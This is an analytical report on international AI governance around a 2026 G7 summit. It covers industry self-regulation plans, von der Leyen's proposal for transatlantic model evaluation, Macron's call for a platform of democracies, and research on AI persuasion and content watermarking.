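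Most of the money would come from the industry, because the body would need highly paid experts and a lot of computing power. To limit the companies' influence, Hassabis wanted independent experts and representatives of the open-source community on the board, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). Fortune also cited a Bloomberg report that the SEC would oversee the body. This makes legal sense because the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to such self-regulatory organisations, but its expertise is in securities, not cyberattacks or biological weapons.

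FINRA has power over brokerages because US law requires most of those that deal with the public to be members, so a firm that it expels loses much of its business. The plan for AI had no such requirement at the start, and a voluntary body could not threaten a developer with a comparable penalty.

Amodei preferred stricter oversight, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he wanted a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a model's release. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all wanted the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach, and they wanted the rules to cover only the few most powerful models.

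### The companies' own standards body

Hassabis had hoped to have his organisation running before the end of 2026. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), an AFP story published by Geo News. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three had been in talks before Amodei publicly called on 12 September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

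Other companies were hostile to the plan. Gomez, who in June had reported a consensus that "we need something", now accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but disputed who should write them, much as Mensch had at Évian. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the plan, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026).

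The three companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight, and the White House had drafted an executive order for it. The draft failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed new regulation. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李).

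On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight on an organisation tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. They planned for it to support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, turn developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, and certify auditors.

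Several important questions were still open:

- The companies had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this work, but some members of the planning group doubted that it had the resources to do enough.
- They had not settled who would have to take part. They did not expect Meta and many open-source developers to be in the first round, though models from those developers could come under the standards later if they became capable enough.
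- They had not set out how SAFA would enforce anything.

The planning group also discussed candidates for the top posts, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed White House science policy under Joe Biden. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety group the companies founded with Microsoft, doubted that another organisation would solve the problem. This person said companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public concern.

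SAFA would differ greatly from the forum that Altman had described to the G7. He had asked governments to make the rules, but three months later his company was planning an American industry body in which, as reported, no government had a formal role. He still supported the wider idea, and called for national and international standards at the UN Security Council on 23 September. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 22 September, 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body.

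The US government chose self-regulation. On 29 September, after a meeting with Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It has four points and concentrates on internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump said the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Meta and Nvidia accepted this text although their chief executives had resisted new regulation. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the commitment a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions of frontier AI governance unanswered.

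LaCasse reported on 4 December, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that several of the same companies had signed another voluntary text in Britain, the Dumfries House Principles. The ten principles grew out of a meeting King Charles III hosted in Scotland and are separate from both SAFA and the G7. As far as is publicly known, the three companies had not launched SAFA by then.

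## Von der Leyen's proposal for US-European cooperation

At the lunch on 17 June, Ursula von der Leyen asked the United States to work with Europe on AI. Five days earlier the US government had barred Europeans from Anthropic's two strongest models, but she did not criticise the order. She proposed joint investment, faster adoption of AI and cooperation on making powerful models safe. She named no sum, timetable or institution, and no formal arrangement is known to have followed by early December.

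### What she said on 15 and 17 June

Von der Leyen spoke about AI on two days of the summit, and several reports merge her remarks from the two. On 15 June she appeared before the press with António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU heads of government. The Commission published her words as *Statement by President von der Leyen with President Costa at the G7* (2026). She called cooperation among the G7 countries "paramount" and said they should exchange information. She also wanted the independent bodies that evaluate models before release to cooperate. She made this request to the whole G7, including Britain, Canada and Japan.

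In a speech on 17 June, von der Leyen told the leaders and executives that the US and the EU "need to be strong partners in AI", according to Hürriyet Daily News. After the lunch she wrote on X, "I believe Europe and the U.S. should work together on AI", Politico reported.

Some headlines described the proposal as a call for an "AI alliance". The word "alliance" does not appear in her statement of 15 June or in the published extracts from the speech and the post. It would suggest obligations, such as a promise not to cut each other off, while "strong partners" and "work together" do not commit either side to anything.

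ICTbusiness placed the request about independent evaluators next to the post of 17 June, which makes the request look like part of an offer to Washington. Von der Leyen's remarks on AI gigafactories, the publicly supported computing centres the Commission plans, also came from the first day. UNN's *EU to develop its own AI infrastructure* (2026) reported her saying that the centres would keep European start-ups in the EU by letting them train models on public infrastructure.

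### The three priorities

The fullest account of the lunch speech comes from the Greek news site To Manifesto. It is a translation and mixes in remarks from 15 June, so its wording is unreliable. It lists three priorities:

- The two sides should lead the adoption of AI in healthcare and industry, and their best laboratories should work together.
- The world should prepare for machines that "will be better at almost everything". This included protection against malicious actors and making sure that "our technology" powers robots and drones.
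- Both sides should make new models safe to use. She observed that the United States had put its commerce secretary in charge of voluntary checks, and that the EU had similar goals as well as legal safeguards.

Her post supports the first and third of these. dpa's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026) summarises it as a call to speed up the use of advanced AI, from industry to healthcare, while keeping the most powerful models trustworthy and safe. To Manifesto is the only source for the passage on robots and drones.

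She also proposed that the two sides "invest together" but did not say in what. Joint investment could mean European money for American data centres, American money for European ones, or shared research. These options would have different effects on who controls the technology.

On the first day, von der Leyen said that Europe and the United States were level in their use of AI, but that much more needed to happen in manufacturing. She said the G7 countries had "to win the battle of adoption".

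For her third priority, von der Leyen praised voluntary checks led by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. This was odd because Lutnick, who was attending the summit with Trump, had just used a compulsory power in signing the order against Anthropic.

### Her reasons, and what the 70% measures

Von der Leyen gave four main reasons for the US and Europe to work together: they use each other's technology, their financial systems are linked, they share security interests, and they make up 70% of the market.

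The financial argument is the most concrete. Banks in Frankfurt and New York lend to each other and settle payments every day, so a cyberattack that stops one can leave the other short of money. Payne and Brice reported for Reuters that security experts thought Mythos could greatly strengthen attacks on banks' systems. The same model can also find flaws before attackers do, but if only American banks could use it to repair their software, they would still be exposed through their European partners. That gives Washington a selfish reason to share the model with European banks and security agencies, though it would not by itself justify opening Fable 5 to the European public.

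The statement that the two sides "use each other's trusted technology" is true but omits how unequal the exchange is. An American cut-off would hurt Europe much sooner than a European one would hurt the United States.

The 70% figure is hard to interpret. ICTbusiness describes it as the two sides' share of "the world market", as does Haberler's *AB'den ABD'ye yapay zeka alanında daha yakın işbirliği çağrısı* (2026), a Turkish report from the same day. To Manifesto describes it as a share of "the global market", and at least one English-language report as a share of the global *AI* market. None of these reports gives a year, a source or a definition for the figure.

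Given the subject, the 70% figure more plausibly refers to spending on AI or digital technology. It cannot be a share of the world economy, because the EU and the United States produce only a little over two-fifths of global output. A combined figure for spending would not show how much each side contributes, or whether it contributes as a buyer or a seller. American companies hold over 70% of the EU's cloud market, so Europe's part of the combined figure could consist largely of customers for American products.

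Buying power still matters for standards, because a developer that ignored a rule applied by both the EU and the United States would lose most of its customers. The figure, if roughly right, therefore supports von der Leyen's claim that the two could lead on safety, but it is not evidence that Europe is strong in making AI.

### Testing planes and testing models

"We test planes before flying them," von der Leyen said at the lunch, according to the extract Payne and Brice published. She added that the US and the EU led the world in aviation safety and could "show the way" in AI too. On 15 June she had also used medical devices as an example.

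In aviation, a manufacturer needs a certificate for each new type of aircraft before it can carry passengers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues it in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU. Under an agreement in force since 2011, each authority accepts much of the other's work, so Airbus and Boeing do not have to repeat every test for the other authority. The comparison therefore involves much more than testing, since aviation also has detailed technical requirements, regulators that can refuse approval, and an agreement that lets one side rely on the other.

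In June 2026, neither American nor European law required approval before a frontier AI model was released, and no agreed threshold separated a dangerous model from a safe one. Models are also harder to test than aircraft. Engineers know what an aircraft is for and can list most of the ways it might fail, but a general-purpose model can do things its developer never looked for. After release, many thousands of people try to get round its safeguards.

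Aviation also shows the risk of relying on a partner's tests. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, investigators criticised how much of the certification work the FAA had left to Boeing. EASA then did its own review of the aircraft before letting it fly in Europe again. A European AI evaluator would similarly need to be able to check a model independently, which takes access to the model, computing power and skilled staff.

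The EU's system for assessing medical devices is a closer match for her "independent entities". Private organisations designated by national authorities assess the riskier devices, and a manufacturer cannot sell these without a certificate. In the published text, von der Leyen asked for the "cooperation of independent entities that are evaluating models before their market release", but she did not propose a certificate for AI models. Her wording may mean only that existing evaluators should talk to each other, which would not oblige a developer to submit a model to any of them.

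She also did not say whom the evaluators should be independent from. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation are independent of developers, but they are part of governments. The American center would find it hard to contradict the commerce secretary over whether a model was too dangerous to export. If the evaluators are meant to settle disputes between allies, they would also need some independence from governments.

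### An example: a new American model on its way to Europe

Suppose an American company finished a model in the summer of 2026 that was better than Mythos 5 at finding software flaws. The company used more than 10^25 operations to train it, the level above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, and wanted to offer it to European businesses over the internet. The table compares what would happen under Trump's executive order of 2 June, the AI Act, and von der Leyen's proposal.

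| Question | US voluntary testing | EU AI Act | Von der Leyen's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must anyone test the model? | No | Yes, the developer | Not specified |
| Who else might examine it before release? | The US government, for up to 30 days | Outside testers, if the developer brings them in | Independent evaluators who cooperate across borders |
| Who would learn the results? | The developer and the US government | The developer and, when it asks, the Commission's AI Office | The evaluators and G7 governments |
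| Does the developer need approval before release? | No | No | Not specified |
| Would Europeans have a right to use the model? | No | No | No |

The company could decline the American test. If it accepted, officials would run a classified test of the model's hacking abilities, but the process would include no step for informing European governments.

If the company wanted to sell in the EU, the AI Act would require it to notify the Commission that the model had passed the threshold and to carry out testing and security duties. It could then release the model without waiting for an answer. From 2 August, the AI Office could investigate after the release and, in a serious case, have the model withdrawn from the European market.

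Von der Leyen's proposal would usefully connect these two systems. If American testers found that the model could break into a common type of banking software, they could tell European evaluators before release, and banks on both sides would have time to repair the software. European evaluators might also catch something the Americans had missed, and developers could avoid running nearly the same tests twice.

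But European evaluators would first need US permission to access the model. They are foreign nationals, so an order like the one of 12 June would bar them unless the Commerce Department gave the developer a licence. The US government would also have to agree to share a classified test or to develop an unclassified one with the Europeans.

A good test result would not secure access to a model. Anthropic had tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government before release, and the Commerce Department still acted against the model three days after it came out. A European evaluator could have examined Amazon's finding and given allied governments an informed view of it, but could not have overruled Commerce Secretary Lutnick. To secure access, the EU would need an agreement on export licences, perhaps with an exemption for evaluators and a notice period before any cut-off. Von der Leyen did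 not ask for an exemption or a notice period in her published remarks.

### Why she praised Washington

Von der Leyen praised American moves to make AI companies introduce powerful models responsibly, Reuters reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026). On the same day, however, Macron called the American reaction "in some regards strictly nationalist", according to Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI on last day* (2026).

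The Commission had already said that the order's restriction showed why Europe needed to rely less on foreign AI. Von der Leyen did not raise that criticism at a lunch with Trump, and Politico observed that the EU avoided making a fuss and pushed for closer cooperation.

Von der Leyen had practical reasons for tact, as a public attack over two AI models could have done the EU more harm than good. Officials from the Commission and ENISA were due to meet Anthropic in San Francisco the next day, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Anthropic could not give ENISA Mythos 5 without a licence from the Commerce Department. Trump was also threatening a 100% tariff on French wine unless a European digital tax was dropped, and the leaders spent most of the summit on Ukraine and Iran, where Europeans wanted his support.

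Von der Leyen's praise was also consistent with her call for governments to check powerful models before release, since the US government had treated a powerful model as a danger that justified intervention. Macron too said it was "a good thing" that American officials recognised the risk. Europeans objected to the sudden exclusion of allies, and von der Leyen could have raised this objection while accepting the safety concern, as Macron did.

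Von der Leyen presented the objection as a common interest, saying that European citizens and companies should be able to "safely use the best AI models". This was a mild request for access. She did not publicly say that the order was wrong or that it should exempt allies, so American officials could welcome the compliment without acting on the request.

It is impossible to tell whether the approach worked. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, after direct talks with Anthropic, and no published account links the decision to von der Leyen's speech.

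### What each side could offer

Von der Leyen wrote in her post that Europe and the United States had "complementary strengths" but did not list them. The American strengths are fairly obvious: the strongest models, the best chip designs, the largest cloud companies and far more investment capital.

Europe has the machines that make advanced chips and many paying customers. In a speech to French employers on 27 August, von der Leyen also cited its industry, researchers and data, The National reported. Records from factories and hospitals could help developers build models for manufacturing and medicine, the fields where she most wanted to see AI adopted. Much of this data is private or commercially sensitive, so Europe could not simply hand it over as its part of a deal.

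The EU also has legal powers that the American voluntary system lacks. Its AI Office can demand documents from unwilling developers. Some of what it learned could be useful to American evaluators, if confidentiality rules allowed the office to share it. In return, those evaluators could share their experience of classified cyber threats, which the EU could not easily get on its own.

American officials, however, see the same legal powers as a problem, and Washington had been pressing the EU to weaken its digital rules. In her speech, von der Leyen presented voluntary American checks and the EU's legal safeguards as though both served the same goal. The Trump administration could equally have used cooperation as an argument for making the EU's safeguards voluntary too.

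The US and the EU tried something similar in 2021, when they set up the Trade and Technology Council. Ministers and officials used it to discuss matters such as export controls and technical standards, and in December 2022 it produced a joint roadmap on ways to evaluate and measure trustworthy AI. The council last met in April 2024, before Trump returned to office. In her published remarks, von der Leyen does not mention the council or any other institution.

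dpa reported that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, also wanted Europe to engage with Washington so that all countries could benefit from the technology. He and von der Leyen agreed on the approach, though neither explained what Europe would do if Washington refused.

### Would the plan make Europe more dependent?

Critics of dependence on American AI have good reason to worry about von der Leyen's call to "accelerate adoption everywhere". The quickest way for a European factory or hospital to adopt AI is to buy the best product available, which in June 2026 was usually American. Each buyer would then train its staff, connect its data and redesign its work around that product. If her plan succeeded, another order like the one of 12 June would therefore do more damage than the first.

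In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips. If "invest together" meant more such purchases, Europe would gain computing power but no control over the supply of chips. Mensch's warning to Politico after the lunch about American-owned standards also applies to shared tests, which would probably start from the methods of the country with the most models to test.

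Von der Leyen argued that Europe should cooperate with the United States while building its own technology. On 15 June she said that Europe wanted its "own AI future", together with trusted partners and "not in isolation". The gigafactories and the two proposed laws on cloud services and chips were the domestic half of this policy, but they would take years.

In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026), Raphaël Bitter of the G7 Research Group argues that most G7 members want both sovereignty and cooperation and do not accept a trade-off between them. He leaves open whether they can pursue the two together in the long term.

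The two aims conflict less in testing than in adoption. If European evaluators regularly examined American models, they would gain knowledge the EU needs whether or not it later builds its own, and give European buyers better information about the models. Wider adoption would increase the harm a cut-off could do unless Europe had guaranteed access or at least a tested substitute. Von der Leyen presented testing and adoption as parts of one offer, though testing is much safer for Europe.

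### The American reply and what followed

The US government is not known to have responded to the proposal publicly. Trump's remark that the leaders had held "a great meeting on AI" was about the lunch as a whole. According to dpa, the leaders discussed how countries could benefit from advanced models but did not agree on a joint declaration about access.

Von der Leyen did not give the idea much prominence afterwards. In *Statement by President von der Leyen at the joint press conference* (2026), issued later that week after a meeting of EU leaders, she mentioned the G7 in connection with trade imbalances but said nothing about AI. EU Reporter's round-up of her summit, *President von der Leyen participates in G7 Summit in Evian*, covers her call for cooperation among G7 evaluators but omits the partnership with the United States. It does mention several of her bilateral meetings and her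 congratulations to Trump on the agreement with Iran.

By late summer her tone had changed. In her August speech to French employers, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the annual conference* (2026), she listed the old assumptions of the European economy, including cheap energy, open trade and American strategic protection. The National quoted her as saying that all of them had "disappeared". She called AI "an economic and technological battle" and told Europe to scale up. In September she promised closer work on AI safety with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

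The part of her proposal on AI adoption continued as a European programme. On 30 November she received a strategic plan from Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, as Gaveas (2026) reported in *Στη φον ντερ Λάιεν η έκθεση για τον μετασχηματισμό οικονομίας και κοινωνίας*. The plan proposes ten measures up to 2030 and lists six priority sectors, including health, industry and defence. It recommends simpler rules, more computing power and retraining for workers. Snabe warned that Europe had little time to close its technological gap with the United States and China. The Commission is due to review progress in March 2027.

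As far as is publicly known, the EU and the United States had not announced a formal AI agreement from von der Leyen's Évian proposal by early December. ENISA had begun testing Mythos 5 in September, but it gained access through its dealings with Anthropic, and this did not amount to the transatlantic evaluation system she had compared to aviation safety.

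## Macron's call for regulation

Macron was blunter than von der Leyen. At the summit's closing press conference on 17 June, he called for international regulation of AI, announced a "platform" of democracies to work on it, and criticised the US order against Anthropic.

Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, raised three concerns about AI near the end of a long statement, after discussing Ukraine, the Middle East, cancer and critical minerals. He wanted AI-generated content to be marked. He said political and business leaders could no longer ignore AI's effect on "our democracies and our societies". He also wanted to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes and from people who could threaten security.

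These concerns call for different measures. Anyone with a good home computer can make a convincing fake video, but in June 2026 very few companies could build a model as good as Mythos 5 at finding software flaws.

English reports of Macron's call use the word "regulate", which sounds more like legislation than his plan for frontier models did. Médias24's *G7 : Macron plaide pour une régulation de l'IA*, an AFP story, reports that he asked to "mieux réguler" AI. The French verb *réguler* covers any way of keeping something under control, while *réglementer* means making legal rules.

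### The harm to democracy

Macron did not specify how AI harms democracy. He probably had fake political material in mind, since he raised the subject together with content marking. In December 2025, an AI-generated video of a fake news report about a coup in France drew more than 12 million views on Facebook. Macron said that an African head of state had written to him asking what was going on, and that Facebook's owner, Meta, had at first refused to take the video down.

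Fakes like this have so far done less damage in elections than many people feared. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. Venezuelan journalists, for example, had used AI presenters to protect themselves from their government. For the deceptive half, they argued that people could have made similar material cheaply without AI. Their sample contains only cases that somebody noticed, and video generators have improved a lot since then.

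Experiments with chatbots that argue with voters give more reason for concern. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), by Hause Lin and colleagues, reports experiments held around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants were randomly assigned to chat with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates, and the researchers measured their preferences before and after. Among some 2,300 Americans, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect measured for advertisements in earlier campaigns. A model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, with 1,530 and 2,118 participants, voters who opposed the model's candidate moved about 10 points towards that candidate.

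*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual made less difference. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

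Participants in both studies had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, which most voters would not do with a campaign's bot. Neither study measured votes cast. Still, the effects are large for political persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that a model's size mattered less than how its developer had trained it to persuade. Strict rules for frontier models would therefore not address much of this problem.

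### How content marking works, and where it fails

Developers and publishers can mark AI-generated content in three main ways.

| Method | How it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Visible label | A caption or logo tells people that AI made the content | Anyone can crop or cover it |
| Signed metadata | The file carries a record of the tool that made it, with a digital signature that reveals tampering | A screenshot does not copy the record, and many platforms delete it on upload |
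| Invisible watermark | The generator makes small changes to pixels, sound or word choice, which a detector can find | Heavy editing or rewriting can remove it, and the reader needs the right detector |

Text is the hardest to watermark because it has so little room for hidden changes. In one common method, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each new word, and the generator slightly favours one half. Readers without the key don't notice, but someone who has it can count how many words come from the favoured half. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 would, give or take 7, so a count of 140 is very unlikely to occur by chance. In a 20-word post, the same proportion is 14 words, which ordinary text reaches about one time in seventeen. A detector with that threshold would wrongly flag many human writers.

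Marking also depends on the cooperation of whoever makes the content. People who run an open-weight model on their own computer can usually switch the watermark off, and a propagandist can choose a generator that never had one. A missing mark therefore doesn't prove that content was made without AI. If most AI content carried marks, an unmarked fake might look more trustworthy.

Platforms are another weak point. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video, with its signed metadata intact, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, in a notice in the description.

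A label can tell viewers that a video of a coup is fake, but it may not make an AI-written argument less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument about a public policy. Some participants saw a label saying that an AI had written it, others saw one saying that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it. The arguments moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the AI label made no significant difference to that effect.

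Macron said that several leaders had stressed the importance of marking AI-generated content, and promised to "push for action at European level". The EU already had a law on this, the AI Act, which requires providers of generative systems to make their output detectable as artificial and people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. The obvious gap is that the Act does not oblige platforms to preserve a mark or show it to users. The EU's Digital Services Act mentions labelling among the measures that very large platforms may take against risks to elections. Macron could have proposed making labelling compulsory, but he did not say in his statement what he wanted the EU to add.

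### Keeping frontier models out of the wrong hands

Macron's aim for frontier models was close to that of the US government. He wanted better regulation to stop them "falling into the hands of authoritarian regimes" or of people who could threaten cybersecurity or society. This aim mainly concerns who gets the models. The Hiroshima code also covers dangers from the models themselves, such as a model copying itself or training other models, but Macron did not raise these in his statement.

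Macron disagreed with Washington over Lutnick's order, which separated Americans from everyone else, including allies. He wanted to separate democracies from authoritarian states instead, and said that the answer could not be "a lack of cooperation between democracies".

The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, the French government's own advisory council on AI, was more sceptical about the danger. *Dependance Day ?* (2026), its note on the Anthropic shutdown, complains that the idea of catastrophic risk from AI has made a strong comeback. The council argues that scientists are far from agreeing that the most advanced models are too dangerous for general use, and that this claim helps a few large companies limit competition and protect their income. It also worries that restrictions on open models would make independent audits harder.

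The council is right that a developer can profit from describing its product as too dangerous to share. Uljan Sharka of the Italian developer Domyn said that US officials "were pushed and forced to take action" by the way Anthropic had advertised its models' hacking skills, according to The National. But commercial interest does not make the claim of danger false. Anthropic's partners had used Mythos to find thousands of serious flaws, and the council does not discuss that evidence.

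A few days later at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, Macron himself called on people to support open source and to "prefer European tech" (Lellouche, 2026, *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source*). This fits badly with what he had said at Évian, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, including people in authoritarian states. In June 2026 the conflict was mostly theoretical because Europe's open models were well behind Mythos 5. But if Mistral or another European developer caught up, as Macron hopes, he would have to choose between supporting the release of such a model and keeping it from the governments he had warned about.

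### The platform of democracies

Macron's main practical proposal was a new forum. In Reuters' translation, published in Atlas News' *X066-FRANCIA DECLARACIONES MACRON G7* (2026), he called it "a kind of platform of discussion and cooperation between some democracies". It would have two tasks:

- Its members would agree on common standards for AI.
- They would share information about the effects of AI on cybersecurity and on security more widely, and look for solutions together.

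Macron wanted to begin with security. "Our relevant agencies must first cooperate", he said, so that governments would have a smooth relationship on these matters, according to *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*, an Associated Press story in SecurityWeek. In France this would involve ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency. This order is sensible because such agencies already exchange warnings about software flaws and could add findings about AI models without waiting for a new treaty or agreed tests.

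Ministers were to meet in September, while France still held the G7 presidency, to "finalize this work", and Macron said that several leaders would also meet. Three months was very little time, since G7 negotiators had spent about as long on a short paper about the meaning of "open" AI.

Macron presented the platform as the next step after the Global Partnership on AI. A group smaller than the partnership's 46 countries could share sensitive information more easily. He did not explain how the two bodies would divide the work on standards, and he did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process in his statement.

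He left most of the design open:

- **Members.** He named none. In the passage of his statement on child protection, he described the G7+, his name for the G7 and its partners, as a group of democracies. Those partners include Egypt, which the American organisation Freedom House rates as "not free".
- **Legal force.** He spoke of discussion, cooperation and common standards, but not of a treaty or of changes to national law.
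- **Enforcement.** He did not say what would happen to a developer that ignored the standards, or to a government that cut off another member.
- **Scope.** He set no threshold for a frontier model and did not say whether the standards would cover open models.
- **Companies.** About a dozen AI executives had just discussed the subject with the leaders, but he did not say whether they would have a seat.

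The word "authoritarian" also poses a difficulty for France, because MGX, a backer of the planned data-centre campus at Fouju, is from Abu Dhabi, whose ruling family does not face elections. A rule against giving authoritarian regimes access to frontier models would have to specify whether such an investor may own the computers that run them.

Macron probably had to stay vague to get American agreement. In May the US government had refused to discuss regulating "industry players", so it was unlikely to accept an enforcement body three weeks later. Macron said the platform was "exactly what we have agreed upon", but none of the nine unanimous statements he listed was specifically about AI. A shorter dpa report, Ghana News Agency's *Macron calls for global AI rules, warns of risks to democracies*, says only that several democratic powers would begin building the platform.

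### His verdict on Washington

Macron thought the US government had recognised a real danger but responded to it badly. According to Arab News, he said it feared that others could use the models "to attack them or attack us". He called that recognition "a good thing" but said the decision was also "a bad thing" because the reaction was "in some regards strictly nationalist".

By saying "attack us", he treated the danger as one that allies shared, which implies that their defenders need the same tools.

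Macron also appealed to American self-interest. According to Stargardter, he argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, and he predicted wider access within weeks. He warned that American AI companies could lose value if access could be switched on and off.

His economy minister, Roland Lescure, had already made a similar case in parliament. According to the record of the Assemblée nationale, he called the order a possible case of "l'arroseur arrosé", the gardener soaked by his own hose, because it had in effect led companies everywhere, including American ones, to do without Mythos. Anne Le Hénanff, the AI minister, went further and welcomed one consequence of the suspension, saying in RTL's *L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West* (2026) that it would allow Europe to reduce its technological dependence.

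The commercial argument is sound over several years but weak in the short run. A bank that builds its customer service on a model it may lose access to overnight will want a discount or a second supplier. But in June 2026 the second supplier of a comparable model would probably also have been American, leaving customers with no better alternative. The argument also depends on Washington's priorities, because a government that believes a model is a weapon may accept lower sales, as the United States does with fighter aircraft.

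Macron also said France would put more money into its own AI industry so that it would not fall behind if international cooperation broke down, a plan the Associated Press called an insurance policy. The press accounts of his remarks at Évian give no amount. At VivaTech he announced new French investment and warned that Europeans would otherwise be consumers of technology made by others, according to Lellouche. His term ends in May 2027, so his successor will decide on most of the spending.

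The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique wanted France and the EU to reserve part of their publicly funded computing power, including the planned French supercomputer Alice Recoque, for research on frontier models. It also suggested recruiting foreign developers whom the June order had denied access to their employers' models. The council found that France offered very few jobs in building or evaluating the most advanced models, so the country would need such people for both Macron's platform and its industry.

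### France's record on AI rules

Macron's call for regulation was a change of emphasis for a government that had spent years trying to lighten the EU's rules. In November 2023, when the EU was finishing the AI Act, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build applications. The three governments argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology. They proposed codes of conduct for developers, at first without penalties. Mistral, then a few months old, had lobbied for the same approach with the help of its adviser Cédric O, a former French digital minister.

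Negotiators agreed to include such rules anyway in December 2023. Days later, Macron complained that Europe would "regulate things that we will no longer produce or invent" and pointed out that Britain would have no comparable rules. France accepted the text in February 2024, after securing some protection for trade secrets and lighter duties for open-source models.

Macron kept pressing for simpler rules. At the AI Action Summit in February 2025, he said Europe had to "resynchronise" with the rest of the world. That November, France and Germany asked for a one-year delay to the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, and the EU later granted a somewhat longer delay.

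Macron could answer that he had objected to Europe acting alone. His statement at Évian that regulation "must be undertaken on an international level" is consistent with that view. A European law puts most of its burden on companies with their main business in Europe, while an international standard would also apply to OpenAI and Anthropic at home. The technology had also changed since 2023, when no model could find and exploit software flaws as Mythos did, and a government may reasonably want stricter rules for a more dangerous product. Besides, the delay France sought in 2025 did not affect the duties on frontier models.

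This answers the charge of inconsistency only in part. In 2023 France opposed the kind of rules that Macron now wanted other countries to help write. Had it succeeded, EU law would not have required frontier developers to test their models, and no AI Office would have had the power to enforce such a requirement from August 2026. Le Hénanff could say on RTL on the first day of the summit that Europe had a framework to keep AI under control partly because France had failed to block those rules.

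France's interests changed less than its rhetoric. In 2023, rules on foundation models threatened to burden Mistral. In 2026, rules on who may use the strongest models would mainly have affected American companies, and a seat on the platform would have given France some influence over them. A standard that also burdened French developers would better test Macron's commitment, but he did not propose one at Évian.

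### A club without China

Macron's platform would exclude China, one of the two countries that lead in AI. China can build advanced models of its own, so rules among democracies cannot keep the technology from it for long. The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique notes that in January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published an open model almost as good as the best American ones, despite US restrictions on chips. If a Chinese developer released the weights of a model like Mythos, criminals in any country could download them, whatever the democracies had agreed.

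Macron offered China a role in talks on the world economy but no comparable role on AI. He wanted to discuss trade imbalances with China, and in December 2025 he had an invitation to the summit put to Xi Jinping. Ifri, the French Institute of International Relations, reports that Xi did not respond positively and that Japan questioned the signal an invitation would send. France instead organised a video conference on 11 June with the G7, its partners and China. Macron said at Évian that China would also be included as the work continued towards the G20.

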